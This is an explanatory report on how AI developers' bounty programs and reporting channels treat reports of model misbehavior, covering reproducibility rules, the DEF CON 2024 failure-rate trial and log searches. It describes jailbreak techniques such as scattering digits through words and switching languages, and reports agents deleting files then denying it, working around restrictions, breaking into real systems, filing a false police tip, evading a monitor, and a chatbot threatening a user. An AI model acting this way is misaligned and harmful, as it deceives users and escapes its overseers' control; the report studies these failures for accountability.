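Google separates its reporting routes more openly than the other developers do. The dedicated bounty for AI products that it announced in October 2025 covers security flaws and some kinds of abuse. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) told people to report content-based safety concerns with the feedback tool inside the product instead. The reason concerns reproducibility, since the tool captures details that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior, such as the user's context and the model version.

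Reporting from inside the product is a good way to supply missing context, because the product can attach details that users can't see. Users also don't need to rerun anything. Microsoft used a similar method in its spring event, where researchers had to click the "thumbs down" button and enter the conversation ID as well as file a report.

But feedback serves a different purpose from a bounty report. Kotsovinos and Flynn write that the safety teams use the details in feedback for long-term safety training across the whole model. The announcement doesn't promise a reply, a reward or a decision on any individual case. If the deletion happened in a Google product, it would probably fall outside the bounty's scope. The user could send it as feedback but might never learn whether anyone had confirmed it.

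### What would stop the deletion report

The following table assumes that the agent had permission to delete files and that no attacker was involved.

| Program | What would probably stop the report | What would happen if it passed that test | Other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Scope, because no attacker abused a flaw | A 2% rate would probably fail "consistently reproducible" | OpenAI's channels for model safety issues |
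| Anthropic on HackerOne | Scope, because the fault is in the model's behavior | The user would need a working proof of concept | Email, with enough detail to replicate |
| Microsoft Copilot | Scope, because there is no security flaw | The failure would have to recur on the latest version | Portal report of "AI derived harm" |
| Google AI bounty | Scope, because no attacker was involved | A reviewer would judge it as a security or abuse issue | Feedback inside the product |

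Reproducibility isn't the main obstacle in any of the four bounties. It matters more on the other routes, where people report the kinds of failure that are hardest to repeat. Anthropic asks people who report by email to include enough detail to replicate the issue. The 50% rule governs few reports, which weakens criticism of it. The bounties also exclude much AI misbehavior, which counts against treating them as the place to report it.

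### Why developers are strict

Developers have good reasons for these rules, and limited staff time is probably the most pressing. Suppose a program receives 1,000 reports in a month, 50 of them describe real problems, and a reviewer needs half an hour to understand and test each report. Reviewing them all takes 500 hours, or about three people working full time, and 475 of those hours are spent on the other 950 reports. If every report came with a demonstration that a reviewer could run in five minutes, the total would fall to about 83 hours.

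Bounty programs for conventional software have recently received many more reports. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its program into a public and a private one after a surge in AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Microsoft received more submissions in the second half of its program year (ITPro, *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*).

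AI has helped people find real flaws as well as write bad reports, so more reports don't necessarily mean worse ones. Microsoft paid researchers a record $20 million that year, and Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft paid $20 million to security researchers in biggest-ever bug bounty payout*, credits AI tools with helping to drive the surge in reported vulnerabilities. This evidence all concerns software flaws, and complaints about model behavior could easily have a different mix of true and false reports.

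A language model can write a convincing account of a vulnerability that doesn't exist, and a reviewer may need hours of expert work to refute it. A working demonstration is much harder to fake than a description. This is presumably why Anthropic reserves the right to close false or theoretical reports "from automated scanners or written by AI" and makes the researcher responsible for checking. A fabricated chat is even easier to produce than a fabricated software flaw because it needs no technical detail.

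Engineers also need to reproduce a failure reliably to test a repair. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the rewards in its separate security bounty and added a multiplier for high-quality reports. Pogorelec (2026) reports the company's reasoning in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that a reliable proof of concept isolates the bug, shows when an attacker can exploit it, and demonstrates its impact.

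Rare failures make it hard to set fair payments. Suppose OpenAI paid its top safety reward of $7,500 for any single harmful output. If a prompt produced one such output in 10,000 runs and each run cost a cent, someone could expect to spend $100 per reward and would learn nothing new about the model. Rare failures also make it hard to identify duplicates. Anthropic pays one bounty for all vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause, but if two users each report a deletion that nobody can repeat, a reviewer can't tell whether the deletions have the same cause or who should be paid.

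### How far those reasons go

The argument about payment is the strongest, but it applies only to payment. A developer can decline to pay for a report it can't reproduce and still keep the report, compare it with later complaints, and look for the original exchange in its records. The need to test a repair is also a reason to measure a failure rather than dismiss it, because the developer has the weights, the system prompt and the server logs, and can run the test far more easily than the user can.

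The argument about staff time is harder to answer, but it may be getting weaker. Pogorelec describes OpenAI's Defense Factory, in which engineers use the company's own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. A developer that can automate this for software could presumably have an agent rerun a saved conversation 200 times and count the failures. It would have to pay for computing, and a person would still need to read the apparent failures, but not all 200 sessions. Automated reruns would do little to identify fabricated reports, though, because most runs would be clean whether the reported failure was rare or invented.

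Under Microsoft's grading, a researcher who reports a real flaw but leaves out a required part of the documentation can still earn a tenth of the full award. But the flaw must be reproducible on the latest version, so even a carefully documented failure earns nothing if the reviewer cannot reproduce it.

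## The 2024 DEF CON trial that asked for failure rates

In August 2024, AI Village, which runs the AI area at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried a different standard of proof. Its event, Generative Red Team 2, was a two-day bug bounty on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. To earn the main award, participants had to show that the model's published documentation was wrong or incomplete, usually by measuring how often the model failed. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part and filed 200 reports, and that the organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 pool.

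The 2023 event had rewarded single bad responses. About 2,200 people tried to make eight models break their own rules (Axios, *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws*, 2024). Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village, told Axios that one-off reports don't identify the underlying reason a model failed.

### Why one bad response wasn't enough

AI Village warned participants in advance that a developer could dismiss any single example as a fluke, because nobody expects a model to be right every time. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, someone who keeps trying will find a failure after about 100 attempts on average. The developer learns almost nothing new from such a failure, even though it is real.

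McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) also argue in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* that a widely used model that correctly refuses 99% of requests for toxic content will still produce billions of toxic responses. If each prompt that produced one counted as a separate vulnerability, the developer might have to disclose billions, even if they all had the same cause. The organizers therefore asked for "flaws", meaning unexpected behavior outside the model's stated purpose and scope.

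This only works if the developer has stated a purpose. Model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits, mostly listed benchmark scores and left out intended uses. For the event, the Allen Institute and the Digital Safety Research Institute wrote a card with deliberately broad claims. It presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses, with a second model, WildGuard, to filter out harmful requests and responses.

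Under this standard, whether a failure rate matters depends on what the developer has promised. If the developer states in the card that the model refuses 90% of malicious requests, a single harmful answer may be one of the expected 10%, but a 30% failure rate contradicts the card. Even a 2% failure rate would contradict the card if the developer had promised 0.1%.

### How reviewers graded a report

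AI Village's *Rubric* set out three criteria:

| Criterion | Question | Possible grades | Grade to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | Does the report show a violation of the model card? | Low, concern, violation | Violation |
| Consistency | Does a published evaluation already cover this behavior? | Inconsistent, consistent, unknown | Unknown |
| Evidence | Does the data support the argument? | Inadequate or unsound, mixed, adequate and sound | Adequate and sound |

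"Unknown" was the best grade for consistency because it meant the report covered something new. Participants could challenge a published result, but reviewers would examine their data more closely. For evidence, reviewers wanted to know how participants had chosen their prompts, how they had changed them, and how many they had tested.

Participants could run prompts on a website called Crucible or write a script with Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They then wrote an argument that the results contradicted the model card and submitted it through Bugcrowd, where they could exchange comments with a panel from the two institutes behind the card. The panel ran quick checks first and closely read only the reports that passed. If it accepted a report, it changed the card and paid the participant. Participants could appeal rejections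 to independent experts.

Reviewers returned most reports at the first check because the problem wasn't significant enough. The most common reason was that the report gave one example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic. This rule saved work because reviewers could return a report without rerunning anything. The remaining reports still took a lot of work, and CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) says the judges worked nonstop all weekend to evaluate submissions by hand.

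### Two levels of reward

The organizers changed the rules after half a day of judging. They raised the award for a report that changed the model card from $50 to $500, and added a $50 award for a single valid prompt that made the model violate its card. The panel regraded all the earlier reports and paid more than 20 of the new $50 awards. Most of these were for jailbreaks, so the organizers stopped giving $50 for them from the second day. A jailbreak could still earn $500 if it exposed a systematic flaw.

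The smaller award helped beginners keep going, but it also encouraged people to mass-produce jailbreaks. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues recommend that developers build their programs around systematic flaws but still recognize single examples, within limits. That seems sensible, since a single bad output may be the first sign of a flaw that someone else has the skills to measure.

### Twenty prompts, 25 times each

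Dustin Farley, who was fairly new to language models, writes in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review* that over the weekend he found OLMo often stopped refusing harmful requests if he scattered digits through the words, so that "How can I" became "H5o5w5 5c5an I5".

The reviewers told him he was onto something, then asked him to quote the part of the model card he was disputing and to compare failure rates. If the card gives a failure rate of X and the participant observes Y, the relative increase is

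(Y − X) / X

Farley went to the reviewers' table and asked what a model card was. By that evening, he had learned that reports now needed at least 20 different prompts. He ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results at 3 a.m., and the reviewers asked for more data.

There is a good statistical reason for this, even after 500 runs. Repeating a prompt measures how often that prompt works, but the claim was about a trick that should work on many prompts. Suppose six of the 20 prompts always worked and the rest never did. The 95% confidence interval for the share of similar prompts that work would be about 12% to 54%, however often Farley repeated each one. If 30 out of 100 prompts worked, the interval would narrow to about 21% to 40%.

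Farley added more prompts, including some that didn't work at all, and the panel accepted the report after another round of revisions. According to the new text in the model card, inserting random characters could reduce refusals of malicious requests from a nominal 90% to between 66% and 72%. The failure rate therefore rose from 10% to between 28% and 34%, an increase of 180% to 240% by the reviewers' formula.

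A success rate of about a third is below the 50% that OpenAI now requires for prompt injections, but it earned the main award in this trial. Farley won a second $500 for showing that OLMo was more likely to write attack code if the user called it "harmless". Seven $50 awards and a $1,000 prize for his body of work brought his total to $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues think that he wouldn't have persisted without the early $50 awards.

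### Laws that didn't exist

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's policy research center CSET, also began with a jailbreak, switching between Japanese, computer code and Korean to get past the safeguards. He earned a bounty after adding statistics to his report. Reviewers had trouble grading other languages, so the next day the organizers required submissions to be in English, which excluded the weakness he had just demonstrated.

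He then looked for a claim in the model card that could harm ordinary users, and chose legal advice. At first he tried to get OLMo to agree with common legal misconceptions, but he had to read every response closely to decide whether it was wrong. Responses about invented laws were easier to score, because any summary of a law that doesn't exist had to be false. When he asked for a summary of a fictional Nevada "AI Sanitation Bill", OLMo gave the bill a number and described its contents.

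Eight of these prompts produced false legal information with high probability. A reviewer told Shea-Blymyer he was close to the larger award but needed 20 different prompts, so he wrote 12 more, asking about other fictitious documents. The extra prompts made it less likely that the problem was specific to a few invented laws. The panel changed the model card to warn that OLMo might accidentally give professional advice and could not replace a qualified professional. Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single report.

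Unlike Farley's trick, this failure didn't require an attacker. A lawyer could trigger it by misremembering the name of a bill. Ordinary failures as well as jailbreaks can therefore meet the standard, provided they happen often enough to measure.

### A record of every attempt

The event's software recorded all of the participants' prompts and the responses, so nobody could submit only the failures and leave out the clean runs. Reviewers could also confirm that OLMo had produced a reported output without reproducing it themselves. When they spot-checked the data, they found several reports whose arguments didn't match it.

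The record left out any testing done outside the event. OLMo's weights are public, so a participant could have tried hundreds of prompts on a private copy and run only the best ones at the event. The measured failure rates for those prompts would still have been accurate, but the prompts would have been a biased sample of what users might type.

Someone also had to decide which responses counted as failures. The software didn't let participants label each response as safe or unsafe, and McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues consider such labeling the most valuable feature to add. Farley lost his last report because he ran out of time to count the results.

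A complete record of prompts and responses also didn't show how the system was set up. While processing reports, the panel discovered that WildGuard was more permissive than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it didn't insert a fixed refusal but sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse. OLMo could fail to follow the instruction, which made jailbreaks easier. Farley's figure of 66% to 72% may partly reflect this setup, and a business that combined the same two models differently could get a different rate.

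### Failures that the standard leaves out

The user who lost the research notes would have had trouble meeting this standard, because a report of one deletion in one session would have been sent back at the first check. If the agent's documentation promised never to delete files without permission, a 2% deletion rate would clearly violate it, so in that respect the standard is easier to meet than a 50% threshold. But the user would have to show that the failure occurred across many different folders and requests, and would need thousands of runs if the failure was rare enough.

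Farley reported that the interface had no conversational ability, so each prompt had to work on its own. This limit came from the software rather than the standard, since a tester could also measure failure rates across saved conversations. But the event provides no evidence about how reviewers would handle failures in long conversations, which are the hardest to reproduce.

Some odd behavior didn't fit the rules. In AI Village's *A series of firsts!*, a security-focused developer from Scotland describes an instruction that sometimes made OLMo give seven or eight separate responses at once. Occasionally, the same output contained both a refusal and the harmful content. The behavior also appeared with innocent requests, but the developer wasn't sure that it violated the model card.

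Statistics also can't determine how large a difference should count. Shea-Blymyer asks whether a card that lists a 95% refusal rate for toxic questions needs correcting if the model refuses only 90% of those about left-handed people. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* encouraged people to look for groups that the model treated worse than average. This is a good way to find hidden problems, but someone who tests 100 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five false alarms if the model treats every group the same.

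The need for tools was a smaller obstacle than the organizers first thought. After the first day, they told participants that changing the model card would require the programming interface. But most of the accepted reports relied on the website alone, although it took negotiation with the panel to settle what evidence would be enough. Today, a coding agent could probably write the prompts, run them and count the failures for someone who can't program.

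### How far the results apply to commercial programs

The event is good evidence that people without training in statistics can learn to measure failure rates quickly. Farley began by asking what a model card was and had a report accepted the next day. But he could walk up to the reviewers' table, and staff from the UK institute helped him use the testing software. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues doubt that the event would have succeeded without this personal help, which would be expensive for a company that receives reports from around the world. The participants were also mostly hackers with similar backgrounds, so the panel received a narrower range of reports than a commercial program would.

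OLMo's developer also wanted people to find fault with its documentation. A commercial developer may be reluctant to publish claims that outsiders can easily disprove. If its documentation promises little, people have little to report under this standard. The panel could also resolve a flaw by editing the model card. A warning about legal advice helps careful users, but it doesn't stop the model from making up laws. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues expected future versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports, but the event didn't test whether they did.

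AI Village changed its approach for its 2025 event. *Generative Red Team 3*, the event's announcement, acknowledges that developers had difficulty using the findings from the first two events at scale because of their formats. The organizers had also assumed that the evaluations behind OLMo's model card were accurate, and found that faulty ones could give false assurance. They planned to pay people for finding errors and gaps in the evaluations instead. This could make reports more useful, because a developer can run a corrected evaluation on every new version of a model, but it would move the event further from the experience of someone who has seen a model misbehave once.

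FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, also draws on the DEF CON trial but requires much less from a report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it on July 1, 2026 as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organizations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). The form has six required fields, including the system involved and a description of the problem. Reproduction steps and statistical evidence are optional, as is a session identifier that could help a developer find the original exchange in its logs. The user who lost the notes could file a complete report without a failure rate, though the developer might still ask for one.

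## Which failures drop out of the record

FLARE-AI accepts reports that don't include a failure rate, but filing a report is only one step in getting a failure recorded. Someone has to notice the failure and report it, the recipient has to accept it as in scope, and a reviewer usually has to reproduce it before anyone logs or publishes it. Failures can drop out at every step, and the ones that do are probably not a random sample.

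### From a failure to an entry

The steps form a chain, so the expected number of entries is a product:

failures × P(noticed) × P(reported) × P(in scope) × P(reproduced) × P(logged)

Each P is the probability of getting through that step for a failure that got through all the earlier ones.

A hypothetical chatbot fails in two ways. Failure A is a jailbreak that people copy from a forum and try 1,000 times a day. It works 60% of the time, which makes 600 failures a day. Failure B is a threat against the user, which the chatbot makes in one of every 100,000 conversations, whatever the subject. With 100 million conversations a day, that makes 1,000 failures a day.

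Suppose a reviewer tests each report with ten reruns and has to start new conversations when testing for the threats. The jailbreak will work at least once in 99.99% of these tests, but a threat will appear in only about one test in 10,000. The other percentages in the table are invented, and they are the same for both failures so that only the reruns affect the comparison.

| Step | Chance of getting through | Jailbreaks (A) per day | Threats (B) per day |
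|---|---|---|---|
| The failure occurs | | 600 | 1,000 |
| The user notices it | 50% | 300 | 500 |
| The user reports it | 2% | 6 | 10 |
| The reviewer finds it in scope | 50% | 3 | 5 |
| It appears in ten reruns | 99.99% for A, 0.01% for B | 3 | 0.0005 |
| The reviewer logs it | 100% | 3 | 0.0005 |

The threats happen more often than the jailbreak works, but the developer logs three jailbreaks a day and one threat about every five and a half years.

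Much of this gap could come from the missing conversations. As in the deletion case, a failure with an overall rate of one in 100,000 may occur 10% of the time once a conversation reaches a particular state. If the threats work the same way, and users send their whole conversations so the reviewer can restart from the right point, ten reruns produce at least one threat 65% of the time. The developer then logs about 3.3 threats a day, slightly more than the number of jailbreaks.

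Closing reports one at a time makes the loss worse. The jailbreak reports all contain the same prompt, so a reviewer can easily see that they belong together, but the threats come from conversations on different topics. In a month, reviewers would close about 150 in-scope reports of threats and might never realize that they described the same failure.

### Which way the bias probably runs

If developers' records work like this, they should contain too many failures that are short, provoked and stable, and too few that are spontaneous, appear late in a conversation or depend on context. Reruns are the clearest cause of this skew, but some of the other steps probably add to it. Someone testing a jailbreak knows what to check for, while a person who asks a chatbot about a medicine and gets the wrong dose may never find out. In the deletion case, the agent denied deleting the notes, and a less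 careful user might have believed it and blamed a syncing error.

Small disadvantages at each step also multiply. A failure that is half as likely as another to get through each of the five steps will reach the record one thirty-second as often.

Scope rules partly offset the bias toward provoked failures, because OpenAI's public safety bounty and Anthropic's bounty both exclude jailbreaks. The bias should therefore be easiest to see elsewhere, such as in reports of prompt injection and in the private bounties that pay for jailbreaks.

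All of this is inferred from arithmetic and the programs' rules. Direct evidence would be a developer's count of the behavior reports it closed because nobody could reproduce them, ideally with the length of each conversation. No such count appears to be public, so the size of the bias is unknown. The DEF CON trial doesn't provide this evidence, because its reviewers sent most reports back for lack of significance without rerunning anything.

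### Software bugs that nobody could reproduce

Software projects keep records of bug reports that developers could not reproduce. *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014) covers 188,319 bug reports from five open-source projects and a company that makes mobile apps. Developers had marked 17% of them as non-reproducible at least once, with the share ranging from 4% at the company to 28% for Firefox. These figures exclude reports that developers had rejected as invalid or as duplicates.

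How many of the non-reproducible reports were true depends on what counts as proof. Developers later marked only 3% of them as fixed. The researchers read 120 of those fixed reports and found that in about 66% of them, developers had reproduced the bug and changed the code to repair it. So only about 2% of the non-reproducible reports led to a repair of their own.

The researchers sorted 1,643 non-reproducible bug reports by cause. In 45% of them, another fix seemed to have already removed the bug, so those users had probably seen a real fault that was gone by the time a developer looked. Another 24% resulted from differences between the user's set-up and the developer's, and 14% from missing information. Only 12% were misunderstandings about what the software was supposed to do.

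The 45% figure is less reliable than it looks. Some developers wrote that some repair must have fixed the bug, but they didn't know which repair. The sample also included all 643 of the company's non-reproducible reports, although the company accounted for only 2% of the total across the six sources.

The company eventually fixed 17% of its non-reproducible bugs, compared with 1% to 9% in the open-source projects. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues suggest that a business has more at stake and may put more effort into bugs that are hard to reproduce. If so, the share of these reports that are confirmed as real depends partly on how much effort people put into investigating them.

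They also give an example of the harm a wrong decision can do. Someone reported a flaw that let anyone post on other people's Facebook walls. Facebook's engineers replied that the report lacked the technical detail they needed to reproduce the issue, and ignored a real security hole.

Firefox automatically closed a bug report as non-reproducible if no second user had confirmed the bug after three months and nobody responded to a warning within another two weeks. This rule would be especially likely to close reports of rare failures. It works well when a fault looks the same to everyone, but would work badly for the chatbot's threats, because a second user would probably get a threat in different words during a conversation about something else, and might not recognize it as the same problem.

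These percentages can't be applied directly to AI. Only 3% of the software reports in the sample concerned bugs that came and went at random, whereas a language model normally samples every response at random, which suggests that a larger share of true AI reports would fail a rerun. But bug tracker users tend to know something about software, and chatbot users may send in more misunderstandings and fabrications. Developers can also often work out which repair removed an old software bug, while a model update may change thousands of behaviors at once.

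The study supports the narrower claim that developers mark many true reports as non-reproducible, even for programs that mostly do the same thing every time.

### Scope rules and false reports

Reproducibility may matter less than the example suggests, because reviewers apply scope rules first. If the developer's rules let in only 1% of the reports about threats instead of 50%, one report every ten days would reach a rerun. The developer would then log only about three threats a month even if it dropped the requirement to reproduce them. If it also went back to letting in half of the reports, it would log about 150. Widening the scope alone would barely help, though, because nearly all the extra reports would fail the reruns.

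This objection is right about the four bounties, whose scope rules would probably exclude the deletion report before anyone tested it. It is weaker for email, where Anthropic accepts complaints about a model's responses but still asks for enough detail to replicate them. A scope rule also can't explain a bias if it removes the same share of both failures. In the table, it halves both the jailbreaks and the threats, and the 6,000-to-one ratio between the final entries comes entirely from the reruns.

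A second objection is that strict triage keeps out false reports, which is a real benefit. Suppose 100 people each report a threat that nobody else saw, and only 20 of them are telling the truth. If the developer logs every report, engineers will soon stop reading them.

But reruns are a poor way to find the 20 true reports. Ten reruns are certain to come back clean if a report is false and 99.99% likely to if it is true, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from them. Rejecting every report that doesn't reproduce would remove the 80 false ones, but also nearly all the true ones. The same test works very well for the jailbreak, because a prompt that works 60% of the time will almost always work at least once in ten tries.

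Strict triage should therefore produce a list that records frequent failures accurately but omits most rare ones. Engineers can reasonably want such a list, since they can repair the failures on it, but it is misleading as a measure of how often a model goes wrong.

### Failures that reach the public without a rerun

Journalists, courts and incident databases don't usually need to reproduce a model's behavior. The AI Incident Database lists the GPT-5.6 deletions because news outlets covered them. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI over agents that allegedly got into the computer systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, during a cybersecurity test.

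Agents sometimes leave evidence where outsiders can find it. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an incident on DSEwiki, a little-known German wiki. According to a September 4 report, a swarm of agents had taken over the site and turned it into their own message board. Because OpenAI had confirmed the incident, a rerun would have added little evidence that it happened.

These public records make up for some of what triage loses, but they have their own biases. A failure is much more likely to reach them if the harm is serious and visible, and if the victim wants to talk to a reporter or a lawyer. Someone who gets a strange threat from a chatbot, closes the window and forgets about it won't appear in any of them.

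Incident databases also can't show how common a failure is. The number of reports attached to an entry measures press coverage, and the databases don't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The GPT-5.6 entry has four reports attached, but there could have been a few deletions or thousands.

### What Anthropic found in its own logs

A developer can also search its own logs, which requires neither a complaint nor a rerun. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which came out on October 9, describes cases that fall into four groups:

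- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and did not name the organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of the behavior "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't complete a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

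In the case that attracted the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. ABC News reports that the instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from sending forms. Claude wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to remember someone matching the description near the street named on the page.

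The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic found the case on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The police then found the tip in the site's records. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

This failure dropped out at the start of the chain, because there was no user to complain and the police didn't know the tip existed, let alone that an AI model had written it. A looser reproducibility rule would have made no difference. If someone had noticed the tip and asked Anthropic to rerun the task, the model would probably have received a different web page, and repeating the test on the real police site would have risked a second false tip.

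But Anthropic had the evidence in its logs for all of those 72 days. Logs are useful only once somebody searches them for the right thing. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news story (Сизов, 2026), reports that this search was part of a wider review that began in July, and that Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could be confident of controlling its agents.

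### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic had already described four more serious incidents in September 2026. In each, Claude was taking a cybersecurity test in which it had to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but the test's builders had mistakenly left a connection open, and Claude broke into real organizations' systems.

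These incidents show how hard it can be to find rare events even with complete logs. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, using an AI agent to speed up the work, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found a fourth incident, dating from January, only in August while gathering files for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

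The first three incidents came from six runs, or about one in every 23,500 transcripts in the first search. Someone who reran tests at random from that pool would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing another incident. Each run in the incidents involved at least ten hours of work. If each rerun took ten hours, running them one after another would take about 80 years.

But the behavior was easy to produce under the right conditions. Anthropic built a new test that recreated parts of the incidents, and found that Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the worst of them, would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models would do so about 30% of the time. So a failure can be extremely rare across a developer's logs and still pass a 50% threshold if someone knows which conditions to recreate. An outsider who had seen only the damage to one of the hacked systems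 would not have known those conditions.

Chance also affected how bad one incident looked. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized the systems were real. When the researchers restarted it from earlier points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most runs. The original log accurately recorded what the model did, but a reader would have thought the model usually behaves better than it does.

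Log searches also miss some failures. Anthropic tested new monitors that search a model's reasoning after the event for signs of sabotage and recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation in which nobody was being harmed. Records based on such monitors will underrepresent failures for which the model's reasoning contains a convincing excuse, which is a different bias from the one that reruns create.

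Outsiders also can't search these logs, and mostly rely on what the company chooses to publish. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to the transcripts and its staff, and says it will publish this kind of finding more regularly.

### Rates too low for a rerun

System cards now include rates for some behaviors that almost no reviewer could reproduce. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, lists what Anthropic's automated monitoring found. The model got around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses. Clearly dishonest behavior and unauthorized data transfers each appeared in less than 0.0002%.

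A rate of 0.0002% is one completion in 500,000. If a user reported a dishonest response of this kind and a reviewer reran an ordinary request ten times, the chance of seeing another would be at most about one in 50,000. The reviewer would need about 1.5 million runs for a 95% chance.

These rates are per completion, and an agent may need hundreds of completions to finish one job. If the model got around a restriction in one out of 10,000 completions, and each completion were independent, a job with 500 completions would have about a 5% chance of including at least one case. The card's figure is an upper limit on detected cases, so the real chance could be much lower, but it could also be higher if the monitoring missed cases.

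Such figures are good evidence that developers can measure failures that outsiders have little hope of demonstrating. They also give a triage team reason to take some unrepeatable reports seriously. If a user complains that Claude got around a restriction, and the developer's monitoring has already found the same behavior at a low rate, a few reruns that don't show the behavior shouldn't count for much against the complaint.

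### What a short list of reports can show

A short list of accepted reports is weak evidence that a behavior is rare. Suppose the developer's list contains no threats after a year. With the numbers in the table, the chatbot made 365,000 threats that year, but the expected number of entries is only 0.18, so there was about an 83% chance that the list would be empty. If the chatbot never makes threats, the list is certain to be empty. Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities were equally likely should still put the chance that the threats are happening at about 45%.

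An empty list would be much stronger evidence about the jailbreak. If the jailbreak worked as described, the developer should log about 1,100 cases a year, so finding none would mean it almost certainly doesn't. A reader therefore needs some idea of how many reports a common behavior would produce before drawing a conclusion from their absence.

The same goes for a small number of reports. When people complained that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux referred to "a handful of reports". Suppose there were five. If every victim noticed and half of them complained, there were about ten deletions. If half noticed and 2% of those complained, as in the table, there were about 500. Losing a home folder is hard to miss and would anger most people, so the true number may well be closer to ten, but we can't determine that from the number of reports.

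## Ways to confirm a report when reruns fail

Even if ten reruns don't reproduce a failure, the report may be easy to confirm, because the developer often has a copy of the conversation. That copy shows whether the failure happened. Learning how often it happens and what triggers it takes more work, but most of the methods start from the same copy.

### Finding the original exchange

In the deletion case, suppose the user sends the conversation ID, the time of the deletion, and permission for staff to read the session. An employee retrieves the record, compares it with the report, and reads the whole context to check whether anyone asked for the deletion. If the record contains the delete command and the agent's denial, the failure happened, even if no rerun reproduces it. If the agent deleted only the cache, either the report is false or the user sent the wrong ID. Microsoft's Copilot bounty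 asks for a conversation ID, which would make this check possible.

Looking up the recorded conversations can separate true reports of a rare failure from false ones, which reruns can't do. If 100 people report that a chatbot threatened them and only 20 are telling the truth, an employee with all 100 records could probably find those 20 in a day.

The record will be incomplete. The agent's command ran on the user's computer, so the developer may have the command and the computer's response, but not the folder as it was before the command ran. One record also isn't enough to tell how often the behavior recurs.

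A shared link can give outsiders some of the same evidence. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan who wanted help with homework about aging adults, that he was "a burden on society" and ended with "Please die. Please." CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* includes a screenshot, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* also lists a public link to the conversation on Google's own site.

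The link made a doctored screenshot unlikely, but people still suspected a set-up. Al-Sibai, in *Google’s Gemini Chatbot Explodes at User*, describes theories that the user had created a "Gem" (a custom Gemini persona) meant to misbehave, or had hidden a message that triggered the response. Reddy told CBS News that he had done nothing to provoke the response. Google could presumably have checked both theories in its records. It said that the response violated its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. It didn't blame Reddy, but it didn't answer questions about whether someone could manipulate Gemini into writing such a message.

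Google accepted the report without publishing a recurrence rate. According to Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, Google also said that this appeared to be "an isolated incident specific to this conversation", but one confirmed case can't show that it was isolated. PPC Land reports that people who continued the shared conversation got more messages urging the user to die. One of them wrote that this happened "pretty often" if the user's message ended with a space.

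Those claims rest on posts on X, so they are weak evidence. The continued chats also don't show how often the original response would recur, because they already contained the first threat, which probably made another more likely. If the detail about the space is right, though, it shows the value of a stored record, because a space at the end of a message is invisible in a screenshot.

Google said it was working to stop people from further sharing or continuing the conversation. This would protect users from a disturbing page but also stop outsiders from testing the failure. A developer could keep the conversation for its own staff and give vetted researchers a copy.

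If a developer looks up a reported conversation and can't find it, the missing record is poor evidence that the user lied. The user may have deleted the chat, the developer may not keep chats of that kind, or another company may hold the record because the user reached the model through its product.

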